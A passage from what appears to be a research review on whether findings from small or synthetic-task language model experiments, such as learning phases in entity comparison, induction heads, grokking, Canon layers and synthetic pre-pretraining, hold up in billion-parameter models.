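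The third level is the gradient, which the researchers measured in selected first-layer neurons during training with 100 comparison examples every 100 batches. They compared gradients using cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. When task examples were present, the similarity between the whole batch's gradient and the one that would best improve the task was 0.08 ± 0.02 in the 1B model and 0.04 ± 0.04 in the 300M model. For the part of the gradient from ordinary text, the similarity was 0.10 ± 0.09 in the 20M model and 0.00008 ± 0.02 in the 1B model.

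This is the weakest of the three levels. The 20M model's average similarity was positive, which means that ordinary text pushed the model toward the task on average, so the average is not evidence of interference. The similarity also fluctuated strongly from batch to batch, which is better evidence, since one would expect this if ordinary text kept disturbing the neurons that the task needs.

Huang and colleagues note that they did not test models above 4 billion parameters, models trained for unusually long on large amounts of data, or extreme task frequencies. In the language models, they varied only how often a task appeared, because the complexity of a natural task is hard to define. They say their account complements explanations based on what a network can represent or how efficiently it learns from data.

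Some of the smallest models' failures could also be due to a poorly tuned learning rate. All five models used the same initial rate of 0.0003, although their widths ranged from 64 to 4,096. Seo and colleagues found that the best rate for an ordinary transformer falls considerably as it gets wider, so this rate may have been too low for the smallest models. A lack of data is less likely to explain the failures, since in the comparison runs the 4M model was trained on about 30,000 tokens per parameter and the 4B model on about 45.

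The study does much of what Steel recommends in response to the extrapolator's circle. The researchers identified competition as a stage where a toy model and a language model might differ, and measured it without having to explain everything else the language model had learned. The comparison supports predictions about the direction of an effect and the order of learning, but not about size and timing, because researchers cannot use the theory to calculate how many examples a 300M model needs before it learns to compare tokens. Khosrowi's objection still applies to models far larger than 4 billion parameters, because nobody has yet measured the competition in them.

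The results also show that the second premise can be false even when the first can be met. In the toy model, every network can learn each task on its own, but a narrow one never learns the rare task as part of the mixture. A small model trained only on biographies does not have to share its capacity with other tasks, and a large model trained on web text has enough capacity for rare facts. In this respect, the small biography model may resemble the large web-text model more closely than a small web-text model does. Researchers could test this by training a small model on the comparison task alone and checking whether its learning curve is closer to that of the 4B model or the 20M model.

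## Looking for the same phases in large models' checkpoints

A shared mechanism makes it plausible that small and large models go through the same phases, but researchers can also look for the phases directly. Some developers publish checkpoints from training large models, so anyone can check whether a sequence of phases found in a small experiment also appears in a model with billions of parameters. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, the closest comparison so far, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) found three phases in models with 163 million parameters, then looked for them in models up to 200 times as large.

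### Which country is larger?

The models had to answer comparison questions, such as whether France or Brazil has the larger area. A model can choose the name that appeared more often in its training text. That gives the wrong answer here, because the OLMo-2 models' training text mentions France about 212 million times and Brazil 67 million times. A model can also always choose the country named first, always choose the second, or compare the areas.

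Chan and colleagues trained their small models on two passes over about a billion tokens, mostly natural text from the OLMo-2 collection. Models of this size did not learn the comparison from natural text alone, so the researchers added generated sentences that stated correct comparisons in the test's wording.

To find out how a model was choosing, they saved a checkpoint every 200 steps, asked it about each pair in both orders, and fitted a logistic regression to its answers. In simplified form, the probability that the model chooses A, the country named first, is

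σ(b + w₁ · log(n_A/n_B) + w₂ · log(v_A/v_B))

where σ turns any number into a probability, n is how often a name has appeared in training so far, and v is the true value, such as the area. The constant b measures the preference for a position. The regression predicts the model's choice whether or not that choice is correct. The researchers then removed one term at a time and recorded how much worse the regression predicted the choices. If it predicts 85% of them with all three terms and 70% without frequency, frequency contributes 15 percentage points. The term with the largest contribution defines the phase.

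This method describes choices but not the mechanism behind them. It can also understate two terms that overlap. Texts tend to mention large countries more often (the correlation between the logarithms of area and frequency is 0.62), so when the area or frequency term is missing, the other can partly replace it.

### How the data change the phases

In the small models, frequency explained the choices best at about step 200 and had lost most of its influence by step 1,000. The next phase depended on the share of generated comparisons in the training data.

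| Share of comparisons | Position phase | Correct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | lasts until the end | never |
| 0.01% | lasts until the end | never |
| 0.1% | short | from about step 2,500 |
| 1% | absent | within the first 1,000 steps |

The model therefore needs a minimum amount of relevant data, much like the models that learned biographies mixed into web text. To check that the model was not just memorizing pairs, Chan and colleagues withheld a fifth of the country pairs from the generated sentences in a run with a 1% share. The countries' true areas explained the model's choices on the withheld pairs about as well as on the others.

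They also changed how often each country appeared, keeping the share of comparisons at 0.1%. In the usual mixture, the most common country had 6,800 times as many mentions as the rarest. The frequency phase became much weaker when they selected natural text that mentioned countries about equally often, and it nearly disappeared when they also balanced the generated sentences. The correct comparison also appeared earliest with the fully balanced data. For people's birth years, balancing the generated sentences mattered more, perhaps because natural text rarely mentions most of these people.

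The researchers changed the data themselves, so this is causal evidence, but they could not change only the frequencies. Balancing the mentions means, for example, replacing articles about American politics with texts about Madagascar, which also changes the subject matter.

### The same order in OLMo-2

Chan and colleagues then applied the regression to 26 checkpoints from each of four OLMo-2 models, whose training did not include the added comparisons. On country area, all four models went through the frequency phase and then the position phase, but only the two largest went further.

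| Parameters | Accuracy at first checkpoint | Accuracy at last checkpoint | Correct comparison appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 59.8% | 60.9% | never |
| 7 billion | 65.1% | 64.7% | never |
| 13 billion | 66.7% | 74.4% | at about 1 trillion tokens |
| 32 billion | 56.4% | 84.5% | at about 400 billion tokens |

Accuracy alone would have been misleading. Each pair appears in both orders, so a model that always chose by position would score 50%, but one that chose the more familiar country would score higher. The 7-billion-parameter model could therefore score 65% at its first checkpoint without having learned to compare areas.

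The researchers tested the largest model on nine comparisons, including the populations of US states and the box-office earnings of films. Each comparison had two variants, one asking for the larger of each pair and one asking for the smaller. At the model's first checkpoint, after 9 billion tokens, frequency was the dominant term in 15 of the 18 variants. These 15 included eight of the nine that asked for the smaller value, where the more familiar name is usually wrong, so early knowledge of the right answers can't explain the result. Some tasks skipped a phase, but the phases that appeared mostly came in the expected order.

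Because the first public checkpoints come so late, Chan and colleagues also repeated the first 1,000 steps of the 1-billion-parameter run. Frequency was dominant at every checkpoint for seven of the nine tasks. The true value was dominant for the other two, which they attribute to noise because the finished model does badly on both. That is plausible, but noise this large also weakens some of the results in favor of frequency. The true value contributed up to 5.4 points for box-office earnings, while frequency was dominant for film release dates with a contribution of only 0.6 to 2.0 points. The agreement across seven tasks is more convincing than any single result.

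### Order, but not timing or cause

The small experiment correctly predicted the order of the phases. Even without it, one could have guessed that frequency would come first and the correct comparison last, but a position phase in between is less obvious. The evidence would be stronger if Chan and colleagues had recorded their predictions in advance, but they report no such record, and they chose the three terms after trying many others.

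The experiment could not predict whether the last phase would come at all. On natural text alone, the small model never learned to compare countries, although the two largest models did. It did learn when comparisons were added, but nobody knows what share of generated sentences corresponds to the relevant information in natural text. The experiment therefore gave no reason to expect the dividing line between models that learn to compare countries and models that don't to fall between 7 and 13 billion parameters.

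The timing was far off as well. The small model's frequency phase had faded after about 260 million tokens, but frequency still dominated most tasks in the 32-billion-parameter model after 9 billion. With a 0.1% share of comparisons, the small model began to compare correctly after about 650 million tokens, while the largest model needed roughly 600 times as many.

The checkpoints also don't show that unequal frequencies cause the frequency phase in large models. All four OLMo-2 models were trained on text with naturally unequal frequencies, with no balanced run for comparison. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that they have no causal evidence at this scale.

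Other checkpoint studies also suggest that the order in which models learn skills is more stable than the timing. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, on 91 simple tasks. They recorded when each model first passed a fixed accuracy on each task, and the rank correlation between two models' orders averaged 0.81. Copying came first, and multistep arithmetic was among the last. The agreement did not hold when the threshold was a fraction of each model's best score. Tasks that a model never learned tied for last place in its order, so some of the agreement may come from models failing at the same hard tasks.

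The order can still depend on the training data. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, gave models prompts that define made-up word endings for "big", "small", "one" and "many". Each prompt shows three of the four combinations and asks for the fourth. A model can apply the definitions or wrongly copy the ending from the most similar example. The researchers blocked attention to parts of the prompt to measure which part controlled the answer. In OLMo-2 7B, control of the answer shifted from the similar example to the requested value between 336 and 630 billion training tokens, but accuracy rose above chance only at about 1.5 trillion.

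When they fine-tuned a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters directly on this task, the two changes happened at the same time, or accuracy improved first. A small model trained only on the task could therefore have shown the wrong order. Chan and colleagues trained their small models mostly on natural text, which may be one reason the order they found also held in larger models.

### Do unequal frequencies help or hurt?

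Balanced frequencies sped up learning in the comparison task, but unequal frequencies shortened the plateau in the biography experiments. Chan and colleagues overlook this conflict because they summarize the biography result backwards. They write that the plateau "shortens under more balanced training data", whereas Zucchet and colleagues report that "imbalanced distributions lead to shorter plateaus".

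The two studies may be measuring different stages. In the biography experiments, unequal frequencies helped only during the plateau, after which learning about the rarest people mattered more. Chan and colleagues measure how well the true values explain choices across all pairs of countries, and most pairs include at least one country that is seldom mentioned, so their outcome is closer to the later stage. They also used only about 215 countries, compared with 64,000 people in the default biography run. Since the plateau gets longer with more people, it may already have been short with so few countries.

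The tasks also differ in whether the model can use frequency as a shortcut. In the biographies, a person's fame gives no clue to their birthplace. In a comparison, the possible answers are the two names, and the more familiar country is often the larger one. When frequencies are unequal, the model can therefore pick the more familiar name instead of comparing the countries' sizes. Balancing the data removes this shortcut.

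Finally, the studies tested very different degrees of inequality. With a power-law exponent of 0.7, in the range that shortened the plateau most, the most common of 215 countries would appear about 43 times as often as the rarest, rather than 6,800 times. Zucchet and colleagues also found that too much inequality was harmful. Chan and colleagues compared extreme inequality with near equality, so they could have missed a benefit from moderate inequality.

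These explanations are compatible, but researchers could separate them by training models to compare invented people whose values are unrelated to how often they appear, and repeating the training with several frequency exponents. If moderate inequality then sped up learning, the shortcut or the extreme frequencies of real countries would probably explain the conflict. If balanced data still worked best, the need to learn about rare people would explain it better. Until then, the prediction that unequal frequencies speed up learning is safe only for the early stage of a task in which frequency gives no hint about the answer.

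### Induction heads

Researchers studying induction heads had already compared phases in small and large models. An induction head is an attention head that continues a repeated pattern. If a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and "Mrs" appears again, the head attends to what followed "Mrs" the first time and makes "Dursley" more likely. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed that such heads account for most in-context learning, which they define as a model predicting later tokens better because it has more preceding text to use.

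"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" tracked 34 transformers through training, the largest with 13 billion parameters, and measured how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, this difference grew from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 in models with at least two layers. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the overall loss curve had a visible bump.

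For small models, the researchers could test whether the heads caused the improvement. Removing them from the network greatly reduced in-context learning. In another experiment, they changed how attention finds earlier tokens. Attention compares the current token with a vector at each earlier position, called a key, and they replaced each key with a mixture

s · kⱼ + (1 − s) · kⱼ₋₁

where s is a number between 0 and 1 that the model learns. A single head can then look for a token by what came before it, which normally takes two layers. With this change, one-layer models acquired in-context learning that they otherwise lacked, and deeper models acquired it earlier. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, explains why this adds to the removal experiment. Removing a head shows only that the finished model needs it, whereas changing when heads can form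 tests whether their formation produces the ability.

Olsson and colleagues had no removal experiments for their full-scale models. They rated the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strong and causal for small models with only attention layers, but as medium and correlational for large ones. They warned that larger models could contain other kinds of heads that work in combination, form at the same time as induction heads, and produce much of the in-context learning. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) cites later work by Yin and Steinhardt that supports this caution, attributing learning from examples in the prompt to a different set of heads.

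The prediction that induction heads form early has held up better, and Aoyama and colleagues made it much more precise. They found that the number of training tokens at which the heads appear is approximately

574,000 · B^0.63 · C^0.38

where B is the number of sequences in a batch and C is their length in tokens. Model size made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion parameters. The predicted and observed values had a correlation of 0.986, although this seems to include the runs that supplied the constants, which makes it a good fit, not yet a successful forecast. The researchers trained models only up to 350 million parameters themselves and used public Pythia checkpoints for larger ones.

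In this case, unusually, small models trained on natural text give a usable estimate of timing. Synthetic tasks did less well. In the theory of sparse attention and its recall task, longer inputs delay learning because the relevant token is harder to find. In natural text, longer sequences made induction heads appear after fewer training steps, though after more tokens. Aoyama and colleagues explain that longer sequences also put more text and more repeated word pairs into each step, which outweighs the added difficulty. So even the direction of an effect can change with the data, and here it also depends on whether one counts steps or tokens.

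Repetition shortened the plateau in the synthetic recall task. But when Aoyama and colleagues raised the share of natural passages containing repeated word pairs, the induction heads became stronger without forming significantly earlier. They tested only a few shares, so repetition could still have a modest effect on timing.

### Grokking

*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) first described grokking in small networks trained on small sets of generated examples, where accuracy on new examples could rise from chance to perfect. Grokking is difficult to look for in a language model's pretraining because the model reads most of its text only once and no one has divided the text into training and test examples for a particular skill.

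Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, examined ten evenly spaced checkpoints of OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter model. They counted a training text as memorized once its loss was low and stayed close to its final value. They report "local" grokking, in which performance on a group of test questions improves only after the loss on similar training texts has leveled off. They found no single moment at which the model had memorized most of its data and then began to generalize.

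Their method produces part of this pattern by itself. They sorted test questions by the checkpoint from which the model's answers stayed correct, so accuracy within each group has to rise around that checkpoint. The delay also depends on which training texts they matched with which questions. They also fine-tuned every checkpoint to follow instructions before testing it. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, object that this fine-tuning makes it unclear whether the changes come from pretraining, and that the study has no validation split.

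Muckatira and colleagues tested models on pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar. They separated those whose key phrase appeared word for word in the training text from those whose key phrase did not. Models with 35 to 130 million parameters generally took longer to reach 80% accuracy on the unseen phrases. For the 60-million-parameter model, the researchers compared this delay with the delays in 1,000 random divisions of the sentences. The delay was significant in at least two of three runs for five of the six grammatical phenomena that met their selection criteria, and the sixth showed no delay.

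This is a better test, but it doesn't establish that the models first memorized the phrases and then learned the rule. Phrases that occur in the training text probably contain more common words, which would make them easier whether or not the model had seen them. A phrase also counted as familiar if it appeared anywhere in the 2,000 training steps, even if it first appeared after the checkpoint being tested. The models are also no larger than many used in synthetic experiments.

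The clearest example of grokking in a fairly large language model is still the addition task that Huang and colleagues inserted into OLMo's training text, which shows that grokking can happen alongside ordinary pretraining. For skills learned from natural text, there is evidence that models learn familiar cases before unfamiliar ones, but no evidence of the long delay and sudden improvement seen in the original grokking experiments. There is therefore little support for predicting that a large model will grok a particular skill.

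### The limits of public checkpoints

Most checkpoint studies depend on what developers chose to save, and the gaps are often widest at the stage of training when small models change fastest. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) reports that Pythia has checkpoints at steps 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512. The OLMo-2 7B checkpoints it uses begin at step 1,000, when the model had already read about 4 billion tokens. If each OLMo-2 batch contained 1,024 sequences of 4,096 tokens, the formula for induction heads implies that they formed after about 1.1 billion tokens, or around step 250. The first checkpoint would then already contain the heads, and researchers could not use these checkpoints to study how they formed.

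Olsson and colleagues trained their own models but had a similar problem. They saved a copy of their small models every 50 steps, which gives about 50 copies between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, but saved their full-scale models only when the number of steps doubled. For full-scale models with up to 810 million parameters, only one copy falls within that period, so the data can't show whether the change was abrupt or gradual.

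Gaps between the later checkpoints also limit how precisely the phases can be dated. Chan and colleagues tested the 13-billion-parameter model after 504, 697 and 999 billion tokens, when its accuracy on country area was 71.7%, 62.1% and 68.2%. Because accuracy varied this much, "about 1 trillion" tokens is a rough date for the start of the last phase. Each model size also has only one training run. The error bars for OLMo-2 reflect three wordings of the question, not different random seeds, so they don't show how much the date would change in another run.

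Checkpoints also don't let researchers change what the model has already read. To study why small models lose the pronoun rule, Li and Sreedhar had to train their own models. Replacing "she" with "he" after every girl's name in a collection of simple stories destroyed the rule in all three runs. But adding supporting examples to the web text on which the model had lost the rule did not restore it, even when they were three times as common as in the stories.

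For early phases, this limit comes partly from the compute that retraining requires. OLMo-2's data and training recipe are public, and Chan and colleagues have repeated the first 1,000 steps at 1 billion parameters. Repeating those steps with balanced country frequencies would test whether unequal frequencies cause the frequency phase in a model six times as large as the one in their small runs. This would take about six times as much compute as one of those runs, using the usual estimate that compute is proportional to parameters times tokens. Training the 32-billion-parameter model until it begins to compare countries correctly would take about 40,000 times as much.

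## Synthetic-task findings re-run at billions of parameters

The most direct way to test a finding from a small synthetic task is to repeat the comparison with large models trained on web text. In Part 4.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu compared architectures on five synthetic tasks, using models with fewer than 100 million parameters. Part 4.2, posted in November 2026, tests several of the small-scale rankings in 64 training runs, with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters and 1 to 2 trillion tokens. Most held up, with exceptions, but one could not be tested even at 8 billion parameters.

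### Five tasks and a small addition to the architecture

Each of the five tasks isolates one skill:

- Depo tests depth of reasoning. The text links each item to a successor, and the model has to name the item k steps after a given one.
- Brevo tests breadth. The text states which items depend on which, and the model has to list everything that a given item depends on, in a valid order.
- Capo measures how many facts a model stores after 100 exposures to each invented biography.
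- Mano tests nested arithmetic modulo 23 without written intermediate steps.
- Lano tests whether a model can learn an artificial grammar in which single tokens are ambiguous.

For most tasks, Allen-Zhu used three levels of difficulty and four model sizes, from 8 layers with a width of 512 to 12 layers with a width of 768. He trained every design on the same data for the same number of steps and kept the best result from several learning rates. A low score therefore means that a design learns the skill slowly, not that it can't learn it.

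Work on these tasks led to a component called a Canon layer. A transformer has to use attention even when a token merely needs to know its predecessor. A Canon layer provides this local information directly, by adding a weighted sum of the current vector and the three before it:

h′ₜ = hₜ + w₀ ⊙ hₜ + w₁ ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + w₂ ⊙ hₜ₋₂ + w₃ ⊙ hₜ₋₃

Here hₜ is the vector at token t, ⊙ multiplies two vectors number by number, and the model learns the weights w. Suppose one number in the vector is 2, 0, 1 and 4 at four consecutive tokens, and its weights, from the last token backward, are 0, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Its new value at the last token is 4 + 0.5 · 1 + 0.2 · 0 + 0.1 · 2 = 4.7. The name comes from the musical canon, in which a melody returns after a fixed delay. A transformer block has four places for such a layer: before attention, inside attention, before the feed-forward part and inside it. Using all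 four adds only 0.07 to 0.15% to the parameter count of the large models.

On Depo, Canon layers let small transformers follow chains two to four times as long. They also raised the number of facts the models stored on Capo by 10 to 15%. The gain in chain length is larger than one would expect from a shortcut between neighboring tokens, which replaces at most one attention layer. Adding Canon layers to the first block alone produced only a small fraction of that gain. In some runs, models learned one-step questions equally fast with or without Canon layers, but learned the longer chains much sooner with them.

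Allen-Zhu's explanation for this is that a model learns one-step questions, then two-step questions, and so on, and has to adjust what it computes at earlier tokens to learn each new stage. Canon layers give the training signal a short path back to those tokens. The small runs support this explanation well, but the large runs provide no test of it because hardly any of the models got beyond one-step questions.

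### The 64 large runs

Sixteen of the runs compared Llama, a standard transformer design, with a version that has Canon layers. The other 48 compared three recurrent designs with and without additional Canon layers. The models in each pair trained on the same web text in the same order. Allen-Zhu trained each model at the two or three best learning rates from a wider search, rather than repeating runs with new random seeds.

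The recurrent designs are Mamba2, gated linear attention (GLA) and Gated DeltaNet (GDN). GLA and GDN both store the context in a matrix S, which they update at each token with a key k and a value v:

GLA: Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ Diag(αₜ) + vₜkₜᵀ

GDN: Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁ + βₜ(vₜ − αₜSₜ₋₁kₜ)kₜᵀ

GLA decays the old memory by the factor α and adds the new pair. GDN reads what the memory already returns for this key and writes only a correction, with strength β. If GDN does better, this more elaborate update may not be the reason. All three designs also contain a short convolution that mixes neighboring tokens, and results on the small tasks suggested that local mixing can provide much of the same benefit as elaborate updates.

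The scorecard below follows Allen-Zhu's own, with qualifications in the last column.

| Finding on the small tasks | 1.3 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, 1 to 2 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Canon layers improve transformers | No clear gain | Gain in every matched pair |
| With Canon layers, using position encoding on only a quarter of the dimensions helps with longer texts | Visible | Visible, but not tested separately from Canon layers |
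| Canon layers help GLA most, then GDN, then Mamba2 | Not visible | Visible, with an exception at 3 billion |
| With Canon layers, GLA matches GDN and beats Mamba2 | Differences within noise | Visible on the benchmark average |
| A cheaper output gate improves GLA and GDN | Not visible | Visible in shorter runs, with no published results |
| Recurrent models are worse at in-context recall | Visible | Visible |
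| Recurrent models learn multi-step questions more slowly | Not testable | Not testable |

Transformers gave the clearest result. Canon layers raised their average over 13 benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.5 points, and in each of the four combinations of size and training length, the worst run with Canon layers beat the best run without them. Transformers with Canon layers also needed fewer tokens to reach the ordinary transformer's final MMLU score. The reduction was about 25% at 1.3 billion parameters, 32% at 3 billion and 28% at 8 billion, so it shows no sign of shrinking with size. But these estimates are rough, since moving the target score by one point changes the 1.3-billion figure to anything from 21% to 46%.

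Training time also falls by less than the number of tokens does. With a simple implementation, Canon layers made each step take about 13% longer, so using 30% fewer tokens would save only about 21% of the time (0.7 · 1.13 = 0.79). Newer code has cut the slowdown to 2 to 3%.

For GLA, the saving shrank with size, from 62% at 1.3 billion parameters to 40% at 3 billion and 24% at 8 billion. If it kept falling linearly with the logarithm of size, at the rate seen between 3 and 8 billion, it would reach zero at about 35 billion. Three sizes are too few to make that estimate reliable, but a developer planning a much larger GLA model should not count on the saving.

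The larger runs confirmed that Canon layers let GLA nearly match GDN. GDN led by up to 1.1 points on the benchmark average without these layers, but adding them to both models brought the two within 0.3 points at every size and made their training losses nearly coincide. GDN still led on MMLU, by 1.3 points at 3 billion parameters and 1.0 at 8 billion.

The order of gains has a clearer exception, which is missing from the original scorecard. At 3 billion parameters, Canon layers raised the benchmark averages of Mamba2 and GLA by 1.2 points each, and GDN's by 0.5. Training loss was the only measure on which GLA gained the most and Mamba2 the least at every size and learning rate.

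One claim from the small-scale experiments failed at 1.3 billion parameters. Part 4.1 states that "Adding Canon layers never hurts" linear models, a family that includes all three recurrent designs. But adding them lowered Mamba2's MMLU score from 45.4% to 43.1%, and the model with Canon layers scored lower throughout the second half of training. Allen-Zhu calls this a genuine regression, although Mamba2's average over all benchmarks did not change.

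### What the models could and could not recall

The in-context recall test gives a model five birth years and one question. With no unrelated text between the birth years and the question, every model scored at least 99%. With 500 unrelated tokens in between, transformers scored at least 99.5%, but the worst recurrent model scored 72.5% at 1.3 billion parameters. The recurrent models improved with size, scoring between 94.9% and 98.2% at 8 billion. With 2,000 unrelated tokens, the best 8-billion-parameter recurrent model scored 68.2%, while both transformers stayed above 97%.

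The small tasks had therefore correctly predicted the direction of the difference. A finer learning-rate search had fixed Mamba's poor results on short synthetic sequences, but here the gap remained after tuning. A popular recall test, in which models look for one conspicuous sentence about a "magic number" in a long text, would not have revealed this gap, because every model found the sentence at least 99.4% of the time in 500 tokens of text.

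In the two-step question, the text gives the birth years of three people and says that each of three others was born in the same year as one of them. The model must give the birth year of someone in the second group. Guessing among the three years is right 33.3% of the time. Even without unrelated text, nearly every model scored within 5 points of that. Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers did better, at about 50%, and adding 500 unrelated tokens removed most of this advantage.

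On Depo, the small transformers with Canon layers quickly became almost perfect at two steps, while the recurrent models struggled to reach 99%. The large runs neither confirm nor contradict this difference, because when no design has learned a skill, the scores don't show which would learn it faster. The large models were trained on a trillion tokens of web text without further training in reasoning, so their results don't show that transformers in general are bad at such questions.

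### Can the small task be the better instrument?

A synthetic run takes between 10 and 128 GPU-hours. Training on a trillion tokens takes about 7,000 GPU-hours for a model with 1.3 billion parameters and about 40,000, or roughly $100,000, for one with 8 billion. Allen-Zhu uses these figures to estimate that a synthetic run is 100 to 1,000 times cheaper.

Comparing single runs slightly understates the compute that small tasks need, because one small-scale finding takes many runs. Testing two designs on one task at three levels of difficulty, four model sizes and four learning rates takes 96 runs. Even if each took the full 128 GPU-hours, together they would use less than a third of the compute of a single 8-billion-parameter run.

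Allen-Zhu set out to check the small tasks against the large runs, but came to think that the small tasks were closer to being a check on the large runs. For comparing architectures, the small tasks reveal differences that training on web text can miss, as it did at first with Canon layers. At 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the layers' effect was smaller than the variation between random seeds, which reached 9 points on one test of extracting information from documents. With better data and at least ten times as many tokens, the gain appeared in every matched pair, although the runs don't show whether the additional tokens or the better data made the difference.

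Applying the same reasoning to every null result is risky. If a large run counts as confirmation when it agrees with the small task, but is dismissed as too insensitive when it shows no difference, then no large run could refute the small task's predictions, and we would learn little about large models from them.

So far, the predictions about Canon layers are falsifiable, because a result in the opposite direction would count against them, as Mamba2's drop on MMLU did. The risk lies in how researchers treat results that show no difference, and there are practical ways to reduce it.

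One is to calculate what an experiment could have detected. If repeated runs of the same design vary with a standard deviation of s points, then an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of d points takes about

n = 16 · (s/d)²

runs of each design. Suppose that s and d are both 1 point. Sixteen runs per design at 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens would take about 22,000 GPU-hours in total, roughly half of one 8-billion-parameter run. If the two designs still scored the same, that would be evidence against a difference of a full point, whatever the small task had predicted.

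Researchers can also include a difference they already know is real, to check that their runs can detect it. In the runs with 100 billion tokens, GLA without its short convolution was clearly worse than the other models. Those runs could therefore detect some architectural differences, and any advantage that didn't show up was probably smaller than this gap.

More runs would not help on multi-step questions while all the models are guessing. The solution is to add two-step examples to the web text, as researchers did with synthetic comparisons in OLMo's training data, and then measure how many examples each model design needs to learn the task. If recurrent models then learned as fast as transformers, the prediction from Depo would have failed at scale. Allen-Zhu recommends putting such examples into the training data early for practical reasons, but the 64 runs don't test that advice.

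I think a small task is the better instrument only for finding out which design learns an isolated skill faster from plentiful examples. It doesn't measure how much this advantage helps a model trained on web text. Chains two to four times as long came with a gain of about one benchmark point, and nobody could have calculated that gain from the chain lengths.

It also matters that one person built the tasks, designed the Canon layers, ran the experiments at both scales and drew up the scorecard. The scorecard covers only findings that the large runs tested, so it leaves out, for example, the finding that recurrent models store about 40% more facts per parameter than transformers. Others can check much of the work because the code, training recipes, results and weights of the 16 transformers are public. The weights of the 48 recurrent models are not, so checking those models would require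 new training runs.

Two much larger open models, Inkling (975 billion parameters) and one from Marin (535 billion), have since included similar short convolutions. This shows other developers consider the idea useful, but it is not an independent comparison of models with and without Canon layers.

### Training on artificial data before real text

Zucchet and colleagues suggested using synthetic data early in pretraining to build circuits that later help with natural text. Several groups have tried something similar with sequences of symbols instead of biographies. They first train a new model briefly on this artificial data, which they call pre-pretraining, and then switch to ordinary text.

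Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) reported in *Procedural Pretraining* that a small model first trained on 2.1 million artificial tokens needed only 55% of the usual 655 million tokens of web text to reach the same loss. They also saw gains in models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. One of their best tasks was Set, in which the model copies a sequence but leaves out duplicates.

In September 2026, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues tested the approach on larger models in *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*. Their main task uses interleaved brackets such as ( [ ( ] ) ), where each closing bracket needs an earlier opening one. They trained models with 500 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on this task for 500 steps, or about a billion tokens, and then on 21 billion tokens from one of four text mixtures. In 9 of the 12 combinations of model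 size and text mixture, the average over ten benchmarks was at least 0.6 points higher than without the bracket training.

The benefit also lasted in two longer runs of models with 3 billion parameters, where it was still 1.2 and 1.6 points after 100 billion tokens. In one of these runs, the model with the bracket phase scored 62.3% after 63 billion tokens, while the ordinary model scored 62.0% after 84 billion. A model with 7 billion parameters gained less, 0.6 points on average, though its largest gain came at the end of training. Most of these configurations were run only once, and the 7-billion-parameter test covered one task and one text mixture.

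Michael Hu and colleagues proposed in *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (2025) that training on brackets teaches a model about nested structure, which then helps it with grammar. The larger study by Yamaguchi and colleagues found little support for this. They called a gain stable if it exceeded the variation between checkpoints. The score on a grammar test showed a stable gain in only 1 of the 12 combinations, while the benchmark average showed one in 10. Someone could therefore have correctly predicted that the method would help while being wrong about why.

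They propose that the brackets teach models to find a specific earlier position in a text. Models with the bracket phase were better at repeating a list of nouns from earlier in the context in all 12 combinations, and the improvement was stable in 7. Predicting how a grid of cells changes from one step to the next also requires looking back, and it helped about as much as brackets, although it has no grammar.

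Retrieval and benchmark scores did not always improve together, however. For the 3-billion-parameter model trained on the OLMo 3 mixture, retrieval improved but the benchmark average stayed the same. In the longer runs, the benchmark average was higher at all 14 comparison points, while retrieval was better at only 10. The new explanation fits the data better than the grammatical one, but it still rests on a pattern the researchers noticed in their results.

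At 3 billion parameters, the Set task lowered the benchmark average by 7.2 points. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that a model can solve Set by remembering which tokens it has seen, without locating any of them. But Jiang and colleagues had found that training on Set can improve retrieval. When they kept the attention layers of a two-layer model trained on Set and reset the rest, its accuracy on a recall task was 89%, compared with 11% for a new model.

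This reversal may not be a failure to scale, because the experiments differed in more than model size. The larger models trained on about 500 times as many artificial tokens, in much longer sequences. They also kept their token embeddings for the real text, whereas Jiang and colleagues reset them. Training a small model on Set under the same conditions as the larger models would show whether size contributed to the reversal.

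### A challenge to the gain itself

In *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining* (October 2026), Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues asked whether training on artificial data is a good use of compute. They held total compute fixed and used between 1 and 10% of it for artificial data or computer code. This did not lower the loss on natural text in any comparison with training on natural text alone. The largest model had 881 million parameters and trained on 50 billion tokens. Even when only 100 million tokens of natural text were available, repeating them worked better than adding artificial data.

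They also reproduced an earlier result in which the grid task lowered the perplexity of a 400-million-parameter model, this time by 5.4%. They then reduced the standard deviation of the token embeddings' random starting values from 1 to 0.02. This improved the ordinary model by 9.0%, and the advantage of the synthetic data disappeared. The apparent benefit of the synthetic task had come from a poor choice of starting values.

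Jiang and colleagues also considered starting values. They shuffled the weights within each layer of models trained on artificial data, which preserved the sizes of the weights but destroyed their arrangement. Accuracy on small algorithmic tasks then fell sharply. This shows that the arrangement matters for those tasks, but not that artificial data would still help with web text if the ordinary model had better starting values.

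Stern and colleagues found that the artificial data helped when added to a fixed amount of real text. It improved a 336-million-parameter model trained with 50 or 100 million tokens of real text, but by a billion tokens the gain had disappeared if the model's starting values were good. Someone who tested only the smaller amounts would have expected the gain to last.

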